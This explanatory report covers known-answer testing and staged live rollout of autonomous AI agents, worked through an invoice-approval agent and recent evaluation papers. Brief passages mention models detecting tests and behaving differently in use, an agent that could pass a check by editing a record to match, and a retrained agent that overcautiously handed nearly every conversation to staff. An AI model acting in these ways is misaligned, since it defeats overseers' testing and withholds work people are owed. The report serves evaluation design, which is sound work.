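# Testing autonomous AI agents on synthetic cases with known answers, then exposing them to live data in stages

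## What known-answer testing and staged exposure are

Known-answer testing checks an autonomous AI agent before anyone relies on it. The agent's designers invent a situation, decide what the correct outcome is, run the agent and compare its result with that outcome. In staged exposure, which comes afterwards, the designers introduce the agent to real work gradually. The agent runs first on recorded data, then on live data where its decisions have no effect. It then makes a small share of the decisions that take effect, and later more of them. Engineers release much ordinary software in a similar order. The order matters more with agents because an agent changes things in the world as it works and can behave differently on two runs with the same input.

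### Agents, tools and the records they leave

Here, an agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take a series of actions without a person approving each step. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to do things such as search a database or send a payment instruction. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, contains a similar official definition, describing an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. NIST restricts its inquiry to systems that can affect external state, meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent system itself. These agents need careful staging because an error in handling an invoice may move money, whereas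 a chatbot's error would only produce incorrect text.

Testing an agent means testing the model together with its scaffolding, the software around it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes this point in its developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A model that reads invoices perfectly will still fail if the software gives it the wrong purchase order. This is one reason general advice on AI testing does not fully apply to agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, excludes agent tests from the scope of its best-practice document. Many of the document's practices apply to agents too, but the network judges that agent reliability, scaffolding design and the set-up of the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which a test runs) need separate treatment.

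A running agent emits records of its actions, tool calls, timings, errors and costs, which are called telemetry. The complete record of a single run is called a transcript or trace. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message reports a successful booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

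Ground truth is the correct outcome for a case, whether or not anyone has recorded it. People in the field use the phrase more loosely. In its comparison of methods, Anthropic writes that monitoring live systems provides "ground truth on how agents actually perform", but also lists among the method's drawbacks that it "lacks ground truth for grading". Both remarks are fair, because live records show what the agent did but seldom what it should have done, and only the latter is ground truth in the strict sense.

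A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, compares what the agent did with what it should have done. A short program is enough when the correct outcome is a single status in a database, but a model or a person is needed to judge whether an agent explained a problem clearly to a colleague. Anthropic recommends using programs wherever they are sufficient.

### The invoice agent

A mid-sized company might use an agent in its accounts department to process invoices. For each one, the agent receives the supplier's document, usually a PDF, and looks up the purchase order that the company issued when it bought the goods. It then approves, holds or escalates the invoice. The payment system pays approved invoices. A held invoice is not paid until the buyer and the supplier have sorted out the amount. An escalated invoice goes to a member of staff, which is meant for cases that the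 rules do not settle, such as an invoice with no matching order.

The company's main rule is that the agent must hold any invoice that exceeds the order total by more than 1%. For a $10,000 order, the limit is $10,100, so the agent lets an invoice for exactly that amount through but holds one for $10,100.01.

A written rule like this makes a known-answer case possible. The designers invent an order for $10,000 and an invoice for $10,400, write down "hold" as the correct outcome, and then run the agent.

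Suppose the agent approves an invoice for $10,100.50 on that order. It should have held the invoice, because the excess is 1.005% of the order total, above the 1% limit. The model may have misread a digit in a poor scan, which is a limit of the model. The person who wrote the agent's instructions may have put 2% where the company meant 1%, in which case the system correctly followed a wrong specification. Or the programmer who built the comparison tool may have divided the excess by the invoice total instead of the order total, which gives 0.995%, just under the limit.

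The programmer's slip is an implementation error, meaning a fault in how somebody built or connected the system rather than a limit of the model or a mistake in the specification. It would affect only invoices in a narrow range (on this order, between $10,100 and about $10,101), and the telemetry would show only a routine approval.

### Three meanings of calibration

The remedy for such faults is calibration, which here means comparing the agent's behaviour with known answers and adjusting the system until the two agree within a stated tolerance. The word has at least two other common meanings, and people who work on AI are likely to think of one of those first.

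This report uses "calibration" in its measurement sense. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines it as a two-step operation. A technician first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to values supplied by measurement standards, then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. For example, a laboratory scale may show 102 grams for a 100-gram reference weight. After repeating the test with other weights, the technician has a table for correcting later readings. The older definition in *calibration* (2001), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, includes only the first step, relating reading to result "by reference to standards".

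Turning a screw until the scale's display shows 100 grams is adjustment, not calibration. JCGM's entry for *adjustment of a measuring system* warns against confusing the two. Calibration has to come before adjustment, and the technician must usually calibrate again afterwards. The term "calibration" is used more loosely here, to cover both the comparison and the correction, but the metrologists' order of work is still worth keeping. If a team edits an agent's instructions before measuring its errors, it will not know what the edit achieved, and if it does not test again afterwards, it will miss cases where a fix for one kind of invoice has broken another.

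The analogy with calibration is imperfect because a known-answer case has no stated uncertainty. Under JCGM's definition of calibration, the standards provide values with their measurement uncertainties, so the technician knows how far to trust the reference weight. The answer in a known-answer case depends on how the designers read the company's rule, and they can misread it.

In machine learning and forecasting, calibration usually means that stated confidence matches accuracy. If the invoice agent stated 90% confidence in each of 200 decisions, about 180 should be right. Calibration is useful, but a perfectly calibrated agent would still get about 20 of those invoices wrong.

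People who build simulations use the term in yet another sense, to mean fitting a model's parameters to data. A hydrologist, for example, adjusts the assumed roughness of a riverbed until the simulated flood levels match gauge records. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be retraining the numerical weights of its language model. A company that rents its model from a developer often has no access to those weights, but it can change the instructions, the tools and the code that connects them, which is where most implementation errors occur.

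### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between checking that a system was built as specified and checking that the specified system suits the job. JCGM defines the first, *verification*, as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". The second, *validation*, also requires that those requirements be adequate for an intended use. JCGM gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. Even if the procedure works on water, a hospital needs separate evidence before relying on it for blood.

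Computational physics has a verification method that closely resembles testing on cases with known answers. *A verified and validated moving domain CFD solver* (Kjeldsberg, Sundnes and Valen-Sendstad, 2023) describes software that simulates blood flow through moving vessels and chambers of the heart. The equations of fluid flow rarely have solutions that can be written down, so developers usually have no exact answer to check a program against. The method of manufactured solutions provides one. The developer chooses a solution first, works backwards to the source terms or boundary conditions under which the equations have that solution, and gives the resulting problem to the program. Any difference between the program's output and the chosen solution is then numerical error. Theory also predicts how fast that error should shrink as the grid and the time steps become finer. The solver's error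 shrank at the predicted rate, which was the developers' criterion for counting the code as verified.

None of this showed that the program described real flows. To test that, Kjeldsberg and colleagues compared its results with existing high-resolution simulations and laboratory experiments. For an oscillating cylinder in a stream, the program reproduced the reference values for lift and drag to within 1%. They quote a common summary, which they call somewhat simplistic, that verification ensures the equations are solved correctly and validation ensures the correct equations are solved.

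Designers of a known-answer case work backwards in the same way. They pick an answer, such as "hold", then write an order and an invoice that imply it. If the agent approves the invoice, something is wrong with the agent, the case or the grader, and the team can investigate. If the agent holds it, the team has evidence that the agent follows the 1% rule on that sort of invoice, but not that the rule is good. On a $2 million order, the rule allows an overcharge of $20,000, and an agent that approves such an invoice passes the test. A supplier who learned the limit could add 0.9% to every bill, and an agent that had passed every test would still pay them.

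A known-answer test can also fail an agent for finding a solution that the test's writers did not think of. Anthropic describes how its model Claude Opus 4.5, on a benchmark task about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's written policy. The grader marked the run as a failure because the solution was not the one the writers had fixed in advance. Anthropic thinks the model found a better solution for the user, though an airline might disagree. Either way, the run revealed a gap in the writers' specification.

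So known-answer cases serve mainly for verification. They can also contribute to validation, since IUPAC's *validation*, an entry in the international chemistry union's compendium of terms, states that the conditions of use "can be real or simulated". How much they contribute depends on how closely the invented invoices resemble those suppliers send, which the designers cannot learn from the invented invoices alone.

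### From invented cases to live work

The later phases are needed because results on synthetic cases may not carry over to live use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that most tests before release take place in controlled environments that "cannot account for real-world dynamics". They also note that some models have been found to detect when they are being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently in use. An agent might likewise recognise a test made up of unusually tidy invoices from suppliers with invented names.

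There is no agreed number of phases. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which sells some of the tools it recommends, has four layers. The first three test single components, components together, and the whole workflow. The fourth is shadow mode, in which the agent works on live inputs while a person or another system makes the decisions that take effect. The sequence below has six phases, divided by where the inputs come from and whether the agent's decisions take effect.

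| Phase | What is known about the correct answer | How realistic the inputs are | What harm an error can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean synthetic cases | The designers fixed it in advance | Low: tidy, invented documents | None outside the test |
| Noisy synthetic cases | The designers fixed it in advance, and it stands if the deciding facts stay legible | Moderate: invented documents with lifelike defects | None outside the test |
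| Replayed records | A past decision by staff, sometimes mistaken | High, but out of date | None, if the tools cannot reach live systems |
| Shadow mode | A fresh decision by staff, which later events have not yet tested | High and current | Very little: the staff's decision counts |
| Limited live work | Known where somebody checks or a supplier complains | Full, including reactions to the agent's decisions | Real, within the share of work allotted |
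| Wider live work | Known for a smaller fraction of cases | Full, with more of the rare cases | Real, and growing with volume |

Realism and possible harm increase down the table, while certainty about the right answer decreases. This trade-off is hard to avoid. The designers know the right answer to a synthetic case because they made the case up, which is also why it isn't real. An invoice from an actual supplier comes with no answer, so somebody has to work it out, and people do this for fewer and fewer invoices once the agent has taken over the work.

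Possible harm does not rise evenly across the phases. It stays near zero for the first four, provided that the team really has disconnected the tools, and then jumps at the fifth, when the agent's approvals begin to release money. The fifth phase therefore usually starts with a canary, a small share of the live work, and should have a written condition, or gate, that must be met before it begins. Certainty about the right answer does not fall evenly either. A replayed invoice from last year may have a more trustworthy answer than one a clerk decided this morning, because the supplier has had a year to dispute it. A company can also regain some certainty during live work by paying staff to decide a sample of invoices independently of the agent, but each invoice adds to the cost, and the answers are still only the staff's considered opinion.

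The consequences of a mistake also change from phase to phase. In the first phase, the comparison tool with the wrong denominator would only fail a test, provided the designers had included an invoice for $10,100.50. In the last phase, nobody may notice the error. It involves only about a dollar per invoice on a $10,000 order. But if the programmer had misplaced the decimal point in the 1% limit, so that the tool allowed 10%, the agent could have overpaid by up to $1,000 on each such order, and the payment system would have recorded each payment as a normal approval.

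## Building a test case whose correct outcome is fixed in advance

The designers of a known-answer case have to invent facts that permit only one correct decision. Someone who writes an invoice first and then decides what the agent should do with it will often leave something open, such as whether the goods arrived. A careful agent may then escalate an invoice that the designer meant it to hold, and the test will record the designer's mistake as the agent's failure. It is safer to settle the facts first, derive the answer from those facts and the company's rule, and write the documents last.

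Several groups published systems in 2026 that build cases with known answers in bulk. Some use the cases to test agents and others mainly to train them, but they build them in much the same way, and the published examples show where the process tends to go wrong.

### Six steps, worked on one invoice

The designers begin by choosing a requirement, here the company's 1% rule. It has to be narrow enough for an observer to tell whether the agent met it. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case generator from the software company SAP in which a language model extracts requirements from the agent's policy document. The model's prompt specifies rules with a clear trigger, of the form "when X happens, the agent must do Y", and includes "Agent follows policies" as an example of a rule too vague to use.

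Next, the designers fix the hidden state, which is everything true in the invented world whether or not the agent looks at it. The company has ordered 40 units at $12.50, a total of $500.00. The warehouse has received all 40, the supplier is on the approved list, and the company has not paid this invoice. The 1% rule does not cover the last three facts, but leaving any of them unspecified could justify a different decision.

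*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a voice assistant from Alibaba, gives a similarly detailed example of a telephone desk that can look up flights and reserve a fare for 72 hours but cannot sell tickets. The hidden state is a small database of flights, customers and existing reservations. One field sets today's date, so a grader can check the expiry date of a new reservation exactly. As a trap, one existing reservation is still labelled "active" although it has expired. A customer may have at most two active reservations, so an agent that counts labels gets the wrong total. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the database so that one run cannot affect the next.

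The third step is to derive the expected outcome. The supplier bills 40 units at $12.80, or $512.00, and the excess is (512.00 − 500.00) / 500.00 = 2.4%. That is above 1%, so the agent should hold the invoice. The designers record the status "held", the reason "price mismatch" and that no payment is made. They need the reason because an agent that misread the quantity as 41 would also hold the invoice, and a grader that checked only the status would pass that agent.

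Then they write the two things the agent may see, the supplier's PDF and an order it can look up with its tools. The agent must not have access to the answer, and even a file name such as "price_mismatch_03.pdf" would reveal it.

The problem is harder when a test includes another party to talk to. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service agent for Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. They split each case among four parts of the test system:

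- a language model playing the customer receives the customer's aim and what the customer knows at the start;
- a simulator of the company's systems holds the true records;
- the agent receives only its ordinary instructions;
- the assessor receives the expected answer and reads it after the run.

This division prevents the simulation from producing the expected result for the agent. Without it, the simulated customer might reveal something the agent has not yet found out, or the simulated system might update the records as expected even though the agent did nothing. In one of their examples, the records show an order as delivered, and the simulated customer is meant to deny receiving it, but only after the agent or an on-screen message has mentioned the recorded delivery. If the agent never checks the order, the dispute does not arise, and the assessor judges the agent on what it did instead.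 A simulated supplier in an invoice test would need the same restriction, or it might admit to a pricing error that the agent had not noticed.

The fifth step is to list what must change and what must stay the same. The invoice's status should change to "held", with the reason recorded. The order, the supplier's bank details and every other invoice should stay as they were, and no payment should appear. If the list covered only the changes, an agent could hold the invoice, change the price on the order to $12.80 so that the documents matched, and still pass.

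Bao and colleagues use separate checks for the two halves. The final database must contain the expected values, and any change outside a permitted "write set" fails the run. A further check covers conduct that a database cannot record, such as reading the flight details back to the customer and getting a clear yes before reserving. A correct final database does not excuse a breach of these conduct rules, and a fluent reply does not make up for a wrong database. Jiang and colleagues combine similar conditions in one formula:

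pass = *R* and (not *P*) and *G*

*R* means that the agent took the required steps in an acceptable order, *P* means that it did something forbidden, and *G* means that the final business records meet the goal. The assessor determines *R* and *P* from the recorded trace of the run and *G* from the business records, so an agent's claim to have issued a refund does not count toward *G*.

Finally, the designers run a reference solution, a short script that calls the agent's tools in a correct order without a language model. The script opens the invoice, looks up the order, and sets the status to "held" with the reason "price mismatch". If the tool rejects that reason code, the case is faulty because no agent can pass it. Bao and colleagues replay a reference solution for each task, then repair or discard the tasks that fail. They also derive the permitted write set from the changes the replay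 makes.

Replay shows that an agent can reach the expected outcome, but not that the outcome is right. If a designer had mistakenly written "approved" as the answer and scripted an approval to match, the replay would still have succeeded. A write set taken from a single solution can also be too narrow. If the script added no note to the buyer's file, an agent that held the invoice and sensibly added one would fail.

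| Part of the case | Content | Who or what can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Hold an invoice that exceeds the order total by more than 1% | The designers, and the agent through its instructions |
| Hidden state | Order for 40 units at $12.50; all 40 received; supplier approved; invoice unpaid | The simulated company systems, and the agent when it looks something up |
| Document | Invoice for 40 units at $12.80, total $512.00 | The agent |
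| Expected end state | Status "held", reason "price mismatch", no payment | The grader |
| Must stay untouched | The order, the supplier's details, all other invoices | The grader |
| Reference solution | Open the invoice, look up the order, hold with the reason | The designers |

### Cases on either side of the limit

An agent with a badly wrong idea of the limit would still hold an invoice that is 2.4% over, so the designers add two harder invoices for the same order. At $12.62 a unit, the total is $504.80, which is 0.96% over, and the agent should approve it. At $12.63, the total is $505.20, which is 1.04% over, and the agent should hold it.

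This pair exposes several faults that the $512.00 invoice misses. If somebody wrote 2% into the agent's instructions, the agent will correctly hold the $512.00 invoice but wrongly approve the $505.20 one. It will make the same mistake if its comparison tool rounds percentages to whole numbers, since 1.04% then becomes 1%. If the limit in the tool is 0.5%, the agent will wrongly hold the $504.80 invoice.

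However, the pair does not expose the implementation error from the first section, where a programmer divided the excess by the invoice total instead of the order total. On $505.20 the faulty tool gives 5.20 / 505.20 = 1.03%, and the agent correctly holds the invoice. The fault changes the decision only for totals between $505.00 and about $505.05. No invoice for 40 units at one price can fall in that range, because each extra cent on the unit price adds 40 cents to the total, taking it from $504.80 to $505.20. The designers need a different order, such as a single machine at $500.00, billed at $505.03. The correct excess is 1.006%, but the faulty tool gives 0.996%, so the agent approves an invoice it should hold. The same order can also test a total of exactly $505.00, which the rule allows.

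How close a test invoice must be to the limit depends on the fault, so "test near the limit" is incomplete advice. Designers who have a particular fault in mind can calculate which invoices would reveal it.

### Choosing a set of cases

Each faulty invoice should be paired with a correct one that differs in a single fact. For the price-mismatch case, the correct invoice bills the same order at $12.50, and the agent should approve it. If the agent consistently treats the two invoices differently, that fact must be the cause. Jiang and colleagues build pairs in the same way. A customer reports that an order has not arrived, and the agent's query shows either that the courier is still on the way or that the courier has recorded a delivery. An agent that gives the same reply to every report of a missing order fails at least one of the two cases, provided that the company's procedures treat them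 differently.

Clean twins also catch agents that are merely cautious. An agent that held every invoice would get full marks on a test made up entirely of faulty ones. Jiang and colleagues accidentally produced an overcautious agent when, as an experiment, they used a few hundred examples to retrain their model to prefer corrected replies over faulty ones. It began handing conversations over to human staff in the first turn. A review of its conversations found errors in only 1.88% of cases, slightly below the 1.97% for the version they put into service, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, against 94.1% for the other version.

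The designers can cover more cases by combining each kind of error with each level of difficulty, which statisticians call a factorial design. Five kinds of error (price, quantity, duplicate, wrong supplier, missing order) and three levels (one line, ten lines, ten lines with a partial delivery) make 15 combinations, plus an error-free invoice at each level. If every quantity error were on a long invoice, the designers could not tell whether the agent had trouble with quantities or with length. Abichandani and colleagues combine the number of rules that a request challenges with the structure of the work, which may be a single tool call, a sequence or a branching series. With at most five rules, there are up to 2⁵ = 32 combinations of rules, including the one that challenges none, and a language model removes contradictory combinations.

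Cases that combine several errors are not always more useful. When an agent fails a case with one error, the team knows where to look. Abichandani and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. When they trained a small model on requests that each challenged one rule, its best-run score on a benchmark rose from 0.35 to 0.67, but when each request challenged two rules, the score fell to 0.24. This is weak evidence about test design because the result concerns training and their benchmarks had only 10 to 15 test scenarios each.

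Even a long list of combinations can leave some decisions untested. If a case has both a price error and a partial delivery, an agent that holds the invoice on price alone may never look at the delivery record, and the case then doesn't test how it handles partial deliveries. Jiang and colleagues therefore count a decision as covered only if a run reached it.

In some cases the correct outcome is no change to the records. For example, if a supplier writes to demand payment of the held $512.00 invoice and nothing about the order has changed, the agent should leave the records as they are. Bao and colleagues treat "no change" as an expected outcome and distinguish two reasons for it. Either the desk can do what the customer wants but a rule forbids it, or the desk has no function for doing it. In both cases the agent must also tell the customer the correct reason.

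Abichandani and colleagues build many of their cases around requests the agent should refuse, and they require records in the database that make each refusal correct. In one example, an airline customer wants to cancel a return flight. The policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, flies business class or has insurance, or if the airline has cancelled a flight. The booking in the database meets none of these conditions, so the agent has to refuse. If the booking had included insurance, the verification step should have rejected the case, because refusing would have been wrong. Similarly, a duplicate-invoice case needs an earlier payment in the company's records as well as a suspicious-looking PDF.

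A crashed agent passes a do-nothing case. Designers can guard against this by also requiring evidence of work, such as the agent opening the held invoice before replying to the supplier. Jiang and colleagues fail any run that lacks evidence of a pass. Bao and colleagues discard and repeat runs in which the test equipment broke down, which is fairer to the agent but requires someone to determine whether the equipment or the agent failed.

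Inactivity can also be mistaken for good judgement. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, tested assistants that watch a simulated phone user and offer help without being asked. On most turns, the assistant should stay silent. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, made an offer on only 14.2% of turns, about half as often as GPT-5, but the simulated user accepted only 17.6% of its offers and the model completed only 3.0% of the tasks.

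Finally, the designers should allow different routes to the same result. The agent might find the order by its number, by the supplier's name or by reading down a list, and the company has no reason to prefer any of these. But it does need the agent to look at the order before deciding. Jiang and colleagues likewise write their required steps to accept any legitimate route to the goal. If a designer requires every call in the reference solution, the test checks whether the agent imitates that solution.

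### When nobody can calculate the answer

In software testing, an oracle is whatever tells testers the correct output, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* challenged the usual assumption that testers have one. Some programs have no oracle, and for others the correct output is too difficult to work out in practice, a difficulty that became known as the oracle problem. People often write a program because they do not know the answer. Weyuker discussed a partial remedy called a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to the same specification. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because they share a mistake.

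The invoice agent has an oracle for amounts, since 12 divided by 500 has one correct answer, but it has none for descriptions. If the order was for 40 boxes of "fasteners, assorted" and the invoice lists 40 boxes of zinc-plated M8 bolts, somebody has to judge whether these are the same goods.

One approach is to test relations between answers. Tsong Yueh Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed this in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. A metamorphic relation states how a known change of input must affect the output. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. Useful relations for the invoice agent include these:

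- Listing the invoice lines in a different order must not change the decision.
- Tripling the quantities on both the order and the invoice must not change it either. The totals $500.00 and $512.00 become $1,500.00 and $1,536.00, which is still 2.4% over.
- Raising a price on the invoice alone may change "approve" to "hold", but never "hold" to "approve".

Reordering the lines would expose an agent that reads only the first page of a long invoice, and the designers would not need to know the right decision for any of the invoices. They do have to repeat the runs, because a single broken relation may be chance. (Later sections use similar altered copies to measure the effect of noise.)

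But metamorphic relations can miss serious faults, so they can only supplement cases with exact answers. An agent that holds every invoice satisfies all three relations. So does the tool with the wrong denominator, which calculates (*I* − *O*) / *I*, where *I* is the invoice total and *O* is the order total. This fraction stays the same when both totals triple and rises when *I* rises.

Designers can also plant known events in real data. Physicists did this with the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors in September 2010, when a few colleagues secretly added an artificial signal. The rest of the collaboration analysed it for about six months and drafted a paper before learning that it was artificial. For the invoice agent, the designers could copy last month's real invoices and raise the price on 20 of them by 3%, after checking that those 20 matched their orders. If the agent holds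 18, it has found 90% of the planted errors. It may also hold 12 invoices that nobody altered, and somebody has to check whether these are false alarms or real overcharges. The 90% also applies only to errors like the planted ones, and real suppliers make mistakes that the designers would not think of.

The remaining option is to ask people who know the work. For the bolts, two experienced buyers could each decide independently whether the goods match, and the designers would keep the cases on which they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common. Suppose each buyer accepts 90 of 100 invoices and rejects 10, and they give the same answer on 90. Buyers who chose at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of invoices (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

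κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The value here is low because only five invoices were on both buyers' lists of rejections. Deleting the ten disputed invoices would make the test cleaner, but also easier than the real work. For this agent, it would be better to keep some of them with "escalate" as the expected answer, since that is probably correct when two experienced buyers cannot agree whether an invoice matches its order.

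### Who supplies the answer in recent generators

Writing cases by hand is slow, so most recent systems use language models for at least part of the work. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGen, a PayPal platform intended mainly to produce training conversations. Each StateGen scenario is a structured file containing what the customer knows, what the company's systems hold, what the customer wants, and the expected final state. Nathani and colleagues similarly define a scenario by its starting data, a schedule of events and conditions for success.

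| System | Who or what writes the case and answer | What checks the answer | What decides whether a run passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues (Qwen-Audio) | A coding agent, under fixed construction rules | Replay of a reference solution, plus checks on the policy clauses under test | Final database, permitted changes, rules of conduct |
| Jiang and colleagues (CARE) | An automatic compiler, from the company's current procedures | All parts must come from the same version of the procedures; a case with a missing part is dropped | Required steps, prohibited acts, final records |
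| Khedar and colleagues (StateGen) | Language models | Programmed consistency checks, then a vote among language models | A language model, scoring the conversation on eight criteria |
| Abichandani and colleagues (EdgeGen) | A language model, using records that it finds in the database | Database queries and a check that the expected response is possible | A language model, using written assertions |
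| Nathani and colleagues (PARE) | A language model drafts both | The researchers verified each of the 143 scenarios | The scenario's conditions for success |

The systems differ most in how much they leave to language models after the case is written. In StateGen, language models also imitate the company's tools and keep its records. The record-keeping model has strict instructions that a tool must find a transaction that exists in the records and return an error for one that does not. Khedar and colleagues report an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for the absence of invented tool calls and results across 49,331 conversations, but a language model gave those scores, and they have not compared them with human ratings. They also warn that their record-keeper is not a database and may make small errors in complicated updates. That risk may be acceptable to a company that needs tens of thousands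 of varied conversations for training. A team testing an invoice agent can use a real database with invented contents, as Bao and colleagues do with their flight desk.

When one language model writes both the case and the answer, the two may not match. Khedar and colleagues call scenarios from language models "fast but unreliable" and give the example of a customer who disputes a charge that does not exist in the company's records. Abichandani and colleagues show worse cases, which an agent could pass only by doing something wrong. These cases come from two older generators that they adapted for comparison. In one, a customer wants to book a flight for Elena Torres, but the expected answer has a different route and a different passenger. In another, the expected answer has a street address where an order number should be.

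Database queries catch many of these mismatches, but a case can be consistent with the database and still be a poor test. One of EdgeGen's own examples lists two rules to test: the agent must give the customer the booking reference and must state the baggage allowances. But the two assertions used to grade the run cover only the choice of airports and the search for a connecting flight, so an agent could break both rules and pass.

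Abichandani and colleagues also had people review a sample of runs that their automatic judge had marked as successful. The reviewers confirmed only 6 of 10 on an airline benchmark and 4 of 10 on a benchmark of phone-like tasks. Faulty assertions, missing details in the task and errors by the judge explained the rest. With ten runs, the true share of confirmed successes on the airline benchmark could be anywhere from about 30% to over 80%, so the study mostly shows that the problem is common.

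A shared misreading is harder to notice. Suppose the model that writes the cases treats "more than 1%" as "1% or more". It creates an invoice for exactly $505.00, sets the expected outcome to "hold", and writes a reference solution that holds the invoice. The records are consistent and the replay succeeds. If the agent under test runs on the same model, it may misread the rule the same way and pass.

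The best protection is to calculate the answer wherever the rule allows it. A program of a few lines can work out the excess from the hidden state and compare it with the limit. The language model then writes only what does not affect the answer, such as suppliers' names, page layouts and covering letters. The person who writes that program should not be the one who wrote the agent's comparison tool, or the same wrong denominator could end up in both. A few answers are also worth working out by hand. For judgements that no program can make, the strongest check in the table is the review of every scenario by Nathani and colleagues, which was still practical at 143 scenarios.

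The designers must also update the answers when the company changes its rules. If the company raised its limit to 2%, the correct decision on the $505.20 invoice would change from "hold" to "approve", and an agent that followed the new rule would fail the old test. Jiang and colleagues regenerate their cases whenever the procedures change and then freeze them, so every version of the agent faces the same test until the next change. They do not treat scores from tests built on different versions of the procedures as a controlled comparison.

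## Why known answers expose implementation errors that live telemetry misses

Telemetry seldom shows what an agent should have done, so people look for errors by comparing cases or time periods. They might notice that the agent holds one supplier's invoices far more often than others', or that its approval rate jumped overnight. An implementation error that has affected every case in the same way since the first day produces no such difference. A known-answer test can still reveal it, because the designers supply the correct outcome independently of the system.

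### An agent that compares each invoice with itself

The invoice agent's comparison tool takes the invoice total and the order total and returns the percentage by which the invoice exceeds the order. Suppose a programmer connected the invoice total (*I*) to both inputs. The tool then calculates (*I* − *I*) / *I* = 0 for every invoice, so the agent approves them all.

Say the company receives 1,000 invoices in the first month, and 20 of them exceed their orders by more than 1%. A sound agent would approve 980, or 98%. The faulty one approves all 1,000, and nobody in the accounts department knows whether the right figure is 98% or 100%, because the suppliers may have made no mistakes that month. The department also has no earlier approval rate for comparison, because the agent has never worked properly.

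The designers can settle the question by planting 20 mismatches. The faulty agent holds none of them. Even an agent that held only half of all mismatches would miss all 20 about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰), so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

Reading individual traces may not help much, because most correct invoices match their orders to the cent. An engineer would therefore expect to see two identical amounts and an excess of 0.00%. A program that fetched each order again and recalculated the excess would find the fault, but it would have to work out the correct answer for every live invoice. A company that can do this easily has much less need of planted cases.

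Outside knowledge also weakens the argument, but only for gross faults. If clerks held about 2% of invoices for years before the agent arrived, a month with no holds would be very unlikely. With a 2% chance of error on each invoice, the probability of 1,000 correct ones in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. An agent that missed one mismatch in ten would be harder to detect, because it would hold about 18 invoices instead of 20, and the number of wrong invoices would typically vary by four or five from month to month.

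To go unnoticed in live telemetry, the fault also has to affect the whole system uniformly. If the company ran the agent on two servers and the wiring fault affected only one, all of the month's holds (about ten) would come from the unaffected server. Chance would produce such a split about once in 500 months, so an engineer who compared the servers would have good reason to investigate.

### An experiment with audit documents

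*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) examines what monitors can detect in a system with faults of this kind. The system processes documents for an audit procedure that looks for bills a company failed to record. Auditors are not allowed to run controlled experiments on clients' financial documents, so the researchers used 120 synthetic bundles. Each contains ten related files from a fictional manufacturer, such as invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements.

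Twenty bundles were clean, and the other 100 each contained one planted error: a wrong total, unit price, quantity or supplier detail, or a date out of sequence. Each of these five types came in four levels of difficulty, from large discrepancies to barely detectable ones, with five sets of documents for each combination. Independent checking programs confirmed that the planted errors were in the right places. The system also processed a clean version of each faulty bundle, for a total of 220 runs.

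The researchers knew beforehand that the system had two integration defects. It identified each document's type on arrival but did not send the type to the component that extracts data, which therefore treated bank statements and shipping documents as invoices. The component that cross-checks documents received no other documents to check against and reported "pass" every time, which is nearly the same fault as comparing an invoice with itself.

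Eight monitors applied fixed rules and statistical tests to the telemetry and produced 10,453 findings. In the 100 pairs of runs, Boston and colleagues could not tell from the monitors' findings which documents contained an error. A defect that produces the same findings on every document hides the errors in individual ones, which they call masking. They expect masking to be complete when the defect operates regardless of content, as both of theirs did. A defect that cut off only long documents would leave errors in short ones detectable, so masking would be partial.

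The experiment illustrates masking well but is weak evidence of how common it is. The system's own conclusions were identical for every document, so the monitors had little chance of detecting a planted error, and the researchers knew this beforehand. They do not give separate counts for clean and faulty runs, so readers cannot judge how closely the two matched. They tested only one system, and four of the five authors work for Reins AI, a company in this field.

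The telemetry did reveal that the system was broken. One monitor, which checks whether extracted data has a basis in the source document, produced 10,057 of the findings, about 46 per run with almost no variation. It didn't depend on differences between runs because its rule contains part of the correct answer, that an extracted value should come from the document. A similar rule for the invoice agent would require the two amounts in each comparison to come from different documents. If someone thought to write that rule, it would catch the wiring fault on the first invoice.

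Another monitor compared the number of documents listed with the number processed and reported a mismatch on every run. The simulator had counted hidden macOS files, so it listed 20 documents instead of 10. The system had processed all 10 real documents. Boston and colleagues explain this in a footnote, but elsewhere they describe the mismatch as a gap in the system's integration. It accounts for 220 of the 243 findings that their sorting rules sent to human investigators. A constant fault in the test equipment is as hard to recognise from telemetry alone as a constant fault in the agent.

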